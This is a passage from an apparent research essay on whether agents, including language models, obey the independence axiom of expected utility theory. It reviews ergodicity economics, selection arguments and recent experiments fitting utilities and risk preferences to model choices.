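| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 131 times the start | 0.005 times the start |
| A quarter | 3.5 times the start | 1.9 times the start |

The high average in the first row comes from a few extremely lucky runs. Ergodicity economics therefore recommends maximising the growth rate a single person experiences over time. When bets multiply wealth, as they do here, this means maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, which makes staking a quarter the best choice. When bets add or subtract fixed amounts, it means maximising expected money. Kendiukhov argues that an agent following this rule violates independence, because how it values a gamble depends on the process it is in.

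A commenter objected that an expected utility maximiser whose utility is the logarithm of its final wealth would make the same choices. Such an agent satisfies independence by definition. It also becomes nearly risk-neutral when bets are small relative to its wealth, because the logarithm is almost linear over a short range.

Kendiukhov replied that the two agents differ when additive bets are large. Under ergodicity economics, an agent should accept an even chance of winning 600 or losing 500 if the process is additive, whereas the logarithmic agent accepts only if it owns more than 3,000. The commenter answered that the logarithmic agent is wiser, since someone with 1,000 who keeps taking such bets could soon be broke.

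Even if Kendiukhov is right that the agents differ, it isn't clear that independence is the axiom that fails. An agent violates reduction if it values the same probability distribution over final wealth differently depending on the process that produced it. If the process counts as part of the outcome, there may be no violation, as Kendiukhov acknowledges. Another commenter thinks the theory violates completeness, because it has no single formula for choosing between a multiplicative bet and an additive one.

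The agent who stakes a quarter doesn't need to be resolute either. After any run of wins and losses, recalculating gives a quarter again, so the agent is never tempted to deviate. The theory also doesn't explain Allais's switch. In both pairs, a person with the same wealth makes a single choice, so if the process is also the same, the person uses one formula for both and obeys the axiom.

### Many small gambles

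An agent that rejects independence may still end up behaving as if it accepted it. Armstrong (2009), in *Expected utility without the independence axiom*, takes a utility function as given and replaces the axiom with two weaker conditions:

- A gamble whose results are spread narrowly enough around a positive average is worth almost as much as getting that average for certain.
- No gamble with a positive average is worth more than getting its average for certain.

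Suppose the agent will be offered n independent gambles, each with an average of at least β > 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the results spread) of at most K. Together, the gambles have an average of at least nβ and a standard deviation of at most K√n. The spread relative to the average is therefore at most K/(β√n), which shrinks towards zero as n grows. By the first condition, the whole package is then worth almost its average. By the second, an agent that turned down a substantial part of it would be left with something worth less. So if n is large enough, the agent must accept gambles that make up nearly all of the available average.

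For example, an agent might value a gamble at its average payoff minus half its standard deviation, a rule that violates independence. An even chance of winning 1.5 or losing 1 has an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 1.25, so the agent values it at −0.375 and refuses it. Fifty independent gambles like this have a total with an average of 12.5 and a standard deviation of about 8.8, so the agent values the package at about 8.1 and accepts it.

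The result depends heavily on its conditions. If one coin decides all fifty gambles, the standard deviation of their total is 62.5, and the agent values the package at −18.75. An agent that judges each gamble separately will refuse all of them even when they are independent. And if the stakes grow with the agent's wealth, K has no upper limit. Kendiukhov makes this last objection, but repeated multiplicative bets favour an agent that maximises expected log wealth, which is still a form of expected utility.

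The result also doesn't apply to Allais's choices, because nobody is offered a sure million repeatedly. Commenters on Armstrong's post debated this at length, and one insisted that people who switch once in a single experiment have lost nothing and have not promised to trade with anyone afterwards.

An AI system that makes many small, unrelated decisions might therefore look like an expected utility maximiser whether or not it accepts the axiom. This is useful for predicting its routine behaviour, but it also makes that behaviour poor evidence of what the system would do in a rare decision with enormous stakes, the kind that worries people most.

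### Selection by markets and evolution

Competition could remove agents that violate the axiom, even if agents don't reform themselves. In the discussion of Kendiukhov's post, Steven Byrnes asked whether AI systems that follow the axiom would gradually gain control of more resources in a free market than those that don't. One reply was that it depends on how we measure success. In the coin-toss example, staking everything produces more wealth on average, but staking a quarter produces more in the typical case. Both strategies maximise expected utility, the first if utility equals money and the second if it equals the logarithm of money.

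The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied this kind of competition in 1992. In their model, traders who save at the same rate compete by investing in risky assets. The market favours traders who invest as if they maximised the expected logarithm of wealth with correct beliefs. A trader who maximises the expected value of some other function can lose out to one who follows this investment rule without maximising anything. Violating independence is therefore a disadvantage only when it leads a trader away from the rule, and many traders who obey the axiom lose out too. In later work, Blume and Easley let traders choose how much to save, and found that in complete markets, where traders can insure against every risk, survival depends on accurate beliefs and patience. But those traders all maximised expected utility, so the model couldn't show what happens to traders who don't.

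The economist Arthur Robson found in 1996 that evolution can even favour violations. If risks are independent across individuals, natural selection favours those who maximise their expected number of offspring, which fits expected utility. The result changes when a whole population shares a risk. Suppose an animal breeds once and then dies. High nests produce four offspring in wet years and one in dry years, low nests do the opposite, and both kinds of year are equally common. A type that always nests high grows fourfold over one wet year and one dry year, which is equivalent to doubling each year. A type whose members each toss a coin grows by a factor of 2.5 every year, since half its members always nest in the right place.

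Each individual has an even chance of four offspring or one, wherever it nests and whether or not it tosses a coin. If it cares only about its own number of offspring, independence requires it to be indifferent between tossing and not tossing. But selection favours animals that strictly prefer to toss. A defender of the axiom can restore it by including how the rest of the population is doing in the outcome. The example still shows that strong optimisation doesn't necessarily produce an agent that obeys independence over the outcomes an experimenter would think to list.

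### What human violations can show about advanced agents

The human evidence counts against the strongest version of the prediction, which is that whatever makes an agent capable also makes it obey the axiom. People are capable enough to build companies and prove theorems, yet many of them have stable common ratio preferences. Bernheim and colleagues found that the common ratio effect does not simply disappear among people who understand the task better. Across species, more capable agents may even obey the axioms less. Bales cites the psychologist Keith Stanovich's observation that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do, perhaps because simpler preferences are easier to keep consistent.

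Human violations also weaken the claim that the axiom is obvious. Most of Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects endorsed independence as a general rule, but when they saw that their own choices broke it, only about a third changed those choices to fit. If the axiom were as obvious in particular cases as it seems in the abstract, more of them would probably have done so. This matters for AI because someone who finds the axiom obvious may assume that any sufficiently intelligent agent will find it obvious too. The evidence doesn't affect arguments that violating the axiom leads to actual losses, since those would apply even to an agent that found the axiom absurd.

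But human violations of independence can't refute a claim about agents under much stronger optimisation. People hardly meet most of the conditions that AI Impacts lists. Someone with common ratio preferences rarely meets a trader who can exploit them, and may never notice a loss as small as the one in the York experiment. People also can't change their preferences at will, whereas a developer can retrain a model. Grace notes that hundreds of thousands of years of pressure have not made people's choices in the Allais paradox coherent, but also that computers have quickly learned to do things that took evolution far longer.

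Yudkowsky's more cautious conclusion is even harder to test on people, because it concerns how a machine would look to observers much less capable than itself. Psychologists find inconsistencies in people about as intelligent as themselves, so their success is weak evidence of whether humans could find any in such a machine.

It is also unclear which human violations of expected utility theory would persist in a more capable agent. A better optimiser would presumably stop choosing dominated lotteries, which caused most of the departure from expected utility in Dembo and colleagues' budget experiment. But it could keep a stable common ratio preference, because an agent that sticks to its plans can have one without losing anything to a trader. Without the careless errors, the agent might maximise expected utility, or it might still violate independence consistently without being exploitable.

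To tell these apart, a researcher would have to compare agents that have undergone different amounts of optimisation. A falling rate of Allais-type switches would support the prediction only if the agents had also become less likely to switch in the reverse direction. If the switches persisted, the researcher would need to give the agents choices in stages to see whether they could still be exploited or had learned to keep their plans.

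## Tests of the axiom on language models

Researchers can present the same lottery to a language model many times and compare models of very different ability. This makes it easier to test on models than on people whether more capable agents come closer to maximizing expected utility, as coherence arguments predict. However, few experiments so far test the independence axiom itself.

### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

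Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. The models dated from 2023 and 2024 and included GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2 and several versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. The researchers asked each question 20 times, 10 with the options in each order.

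They then assumed that the utility of each outcome varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ². The chance that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model chooses the better outcome 84% of the time. The researchers looked for the means and variances that best matched the choices, and tested them on comparisons they had held back.

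For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of the held-out comparisons, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random. This accuracy rose with a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects (correlation 0.76). For the largest models, less than 1% of the sampled triples were preference cycles.

Pooling answers may make a model look more consistent than it is. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) found that combining a model's answers about moral trade-offs produced a transitive ranking that matched none of the individual sets of choices.

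A model that always answers "A", whichever option has that label, is also hard to interpret. Mazeika and colleagues count this as indifference, and show that the utilities fit better when they do. But a model with a gap in its preferences, like the one in Thornley's example of the egg and the album, could answer in the same way. To tell indifference from a gap, one would have to add a dollar to one option and see whether the model then chose it consistently. The distinction also matters for independence because, as *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out, on the philosopher Isaac Levi's analysis Allais's choices come from incomplete preferences and don't violate independence.

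### Whether lotteries are worth their expected utility

A ranking of sure outcomes can't test independence, so Mazeika and colleagues also asked models about lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They fitted a utility to each lottery from the model's choices, as they had for sure outcomes. They also calculated each lottery's expected utility by multiplying the fitted utility of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. The average gap between the two values was smaller for models with higher MMLU scores, with a correlation of −0.87.

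In a second version, the model had to supply the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election should be an average over the possible candidates, weighted by how likely each is to win. Mazeika and colleagues report a correlation of −0.68 for this version.

I think these correlations are real evidence of a trend, but the test is a poor measure of the independence axiom, for three reasons.

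An agent can obey the axiom and still fail the test. Suppose a model has linear utility for money, so it treats an even chance of $100 or nothing as exactly as good as a sure $50. If it chooses much more consistently between $0 and $50 than between $50 and $100, the fit might give $0, $50 and $100 utilities of −1, 0.5 and 1. The gamble also gets 0.5, because it is as good as $50, but the average utility of its outcomes is 0. The gap arises because the fit uses consistency of choice to measure how much better one outcome is than another, and the axiom doesn't require the two to match.

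The test is also too coarse to detect an Allais-type switch, so a model could do as well as the best ones here and still make the common ratio switch every time. The average gap fell from roughly 1 in the weakest models to roughly 0.3 in the strongest, which is still about 5% of a utility scale that runs from about −3 to 3. In the common ratio example with u(3,000) = 0.85, the two options in the second pair differ by only 1.25% of the range between nothing and 4,000.

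Some of the improvement may also come from better comprehension. If utilities have a standard deviation of about 1, a model that valued 50-50 lotteries between two outcomes at random would have an average gap of about 1, as the weakest models do. These models may have failed to understand the lotteries, rather than having human-like attitudes to risk that stronger models lost.

### Testing the axiom directly

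*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) tested all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. For independence, it checked whether a model's preference between two lotteries stayed the same when both were mixed with a third. In every model family tested, models that generated a chain of reasoning before answering ("thinking" models) complied more often than models that answered immediately.

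But the questions were easy. The prompt gave the model the goal of maximising its monetary gain, so a cautious model had to ignore its caution to follow instructions. In the example that Tak and colleagues print, one option offers a 67% chance of $30 and the other a 67% chance of $20, and both otherwise pay $10. Anyone who prefers more money to less takes the first, including the rank-dependent maximisers who make Allais's switches. A model that gets this wrong has failed to notice that one lottery is plainly better, so a high score on questions like this is very weak evidence about the common ratio effect.

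Tak and colleagues' other risk tasks are more informative, because the prompts didn't state a goal. Models chose between a sure amount of $10 to $100 and a gamble with a 30% to 70% chance of winning. The gamble's expected value was 5% to 15% above or below the sure amount. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, switched sharply from the sure amount to the gamble once the gamble was worth more on average. Its fitted utility and weighting functions were both close to linear. Models that answered without thinking, including some of the same models with thinking turned off, often hardly responded to the expected value.

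An agent with linear utility and linear probability weighting maximises expected money, so Qwen3-4B would probably obey the axiom if asked Kahneman and Tversky's questions with new numbers. This is an extrapolation because the tasks did not include probabilities near 0 and 1, where people's weighting is most distorted.

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found a similar division among 20 models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning models came close to maximising the expected payoff, and their choices changed little with the order of the options or with whether they were described as gains or losses. Conversational models were less rational by this standard and slightly more like the people in a matching experiment. Comparisons between pairs of open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning is a key reason for the difference.

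The standard of rationality here is maximising expected money, which is much stricter than maximising expected utility. A model that always chose a sure 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000 would score lower, even though its choices could satisfy every axiom.

### Estimates of curvature and weighting

Other experiments have fitted prospect theory to models' choices, and the results disagree with each other about as much as the human ones do.

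*Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) found that larger models' choices fit prospect theory better, with utility exponents mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with about 1 for Qwen3-4B. Two models gave no stable estimates. The lower exponents indicate strong caution, but they don't show whether a model violates independence, because utility curvature alone can't produce an Allais-type switch.

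Estimates of probability weighting support the coherence prediction less well. In a betting task with red and blue boxes, *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that every model distorted probabilities more than the human participants did. Models can evidently do well on a task despite such distortion. Gemini and one of the two GPT models were more cautious than people, while the other GPT model, Claude and DeepSeek sought risk.

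*Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) mapped the preferences of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct across the whole probability triangle. The map did not resemble the pattern that either expected utility or cumulative prospect theory predicts. That comparison was by eye, but it is a reason for caution about the other estimates, because fitting software will return a curvature and a weighting parameter for almost any set of choices, including choices that neither theory describes.

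Some newer work can't separate the two components. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) uses certainty equivalents for 50–50 gambles, which mix the two. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), which covers models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, found that gains and losses differed in scale but had about the same curvature. In models, as in people, treating losses differently from gains is compatible with independence.

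*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that its models violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives more than any other condition tested. Despite the similar name, this condition is different from the independence axiom and concerns adding options to a menu. Unlike the students in Dembo and colleagues' budget experiment, the models uniformly respected stochastic dominance, meaning that they preferred a portfolio that was better whatever one's attitude to risk.

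### What a model's answers reveal

Language models' training data includes many discussions of the Allais paradox, with both the usual human answers and textbook explanations of why those answers are inconsistent. A model's answers to Allais's original problems may therefore be recalled from this text, whether or not they match the usual human ones. New prizes and probabilities make recall harder, but a model may still recognise the structure of the problem.

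*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by using invented currencies. The prompt tells the model that Tenits and Tanas are worth the same, but that people prefer, for example, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The model then chooses between a safe amount in one currency and a lottery that pays 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability. A model that accepts fewer than 10 Tenits for sure is giving up money to copy a preference it read in the prompt. The researchers attribute models' decision biases to this kind of copying.

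Wording strongly affects some choices. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3 to act as a mildly fearful person, it never gambled. In one example, the model had to choose between saving one life for sure and an option with a 25% chance of saving five lives that would otherwise save three. It calculated that the second option saved 3.5 lives on average, but chose to save one because it was supposed to be fearful. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) likewise found that the description of a scenario affected how much risk models took, in tests that included GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.

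Mazeika and colleagues, by contrast, found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed much the same across seven languages, different option labels, typing errors and long passages of unrelated code. These results don't conflict. Most pairs from a list of 500 varied outcomes differ enough in utility that small changes won't reverse the model's preference, and none of these changes involved asking the model to play a different character.

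A model's stated choice may also have little to do with what it does in a task. In one transcript from Tak and colleagues, Qwen3-8B chooses between $20 and $30. It reasons that an AI can't receive money and concludes that it should answer "Indifferent", but then answers $30.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) investigated the link more systematically with seven newer models: DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.4-mini, GLM-5.1, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.6-Plus. Fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, but the preferences did not work as incentives when the researchers used them in behavioural experiments. Mazeika and colleagues had found a stronger link in open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time, though they were still only stating a choice.

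Observing risky choices inside a task would be better. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) does this by offering models contracts that they can accept or decline based on their estimated chance of success. However, it assumes expected utility in order to estimate each model's utility function from these decisions, so it doesn't test independence.

### Whether compliance rises with capability

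The evidence for the predicted trend is strongest for reasoning. The same model responded much more sharply to expected value with thinking turned on, and that comparison holds most other factors fixed.

The evidence on whether larger or more capable models come closer to expected utility is mixed. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models did. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* found that larger models came closer to prospect theory. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) found that as models became larger or more advanced, their answers to questions about preferences became more human-like and less consistent with expected utility. Its most advanced models included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus gave the human answer to four of the six questions. Larger models plausibly get better at imitating people unless something else in their training leads them to calculate.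 The studies also asked different questions, and a model's average over many lotteries can move closer to expected utility while its answers to a few well-known problems move further away.

Even where the trend appears, coherence arguments probably don't explain it. In those arguments, an agent becomes coherent because incoherence leaves it worse off by its own standards. A model trained on mathematics learns to multiply payoffs by probabilities and pick the larger total because that gives the right answer to mathematics problems. It obeys independence as a side effect, though no trader has ever exploited it. AI Impacts did list designers as one possible source of coherence, so this explanation doesn't refute the prediction. But it gives less reason to expect models to obey independence when the outcomes aren't amounts of money and there is no obvious total to calculate.

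A better test would use pairs of lotteries that differ only by a common ratio or a common consequence, with no instruction to maximise money. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) suggests generating choice problems artificially, which would help prevent models from recalling problems they have already seen. Some prizes should be things other than money, and the sure option should be attractive enough that a model sometimes takes it, since a model that always gambles can't show the standard effect.
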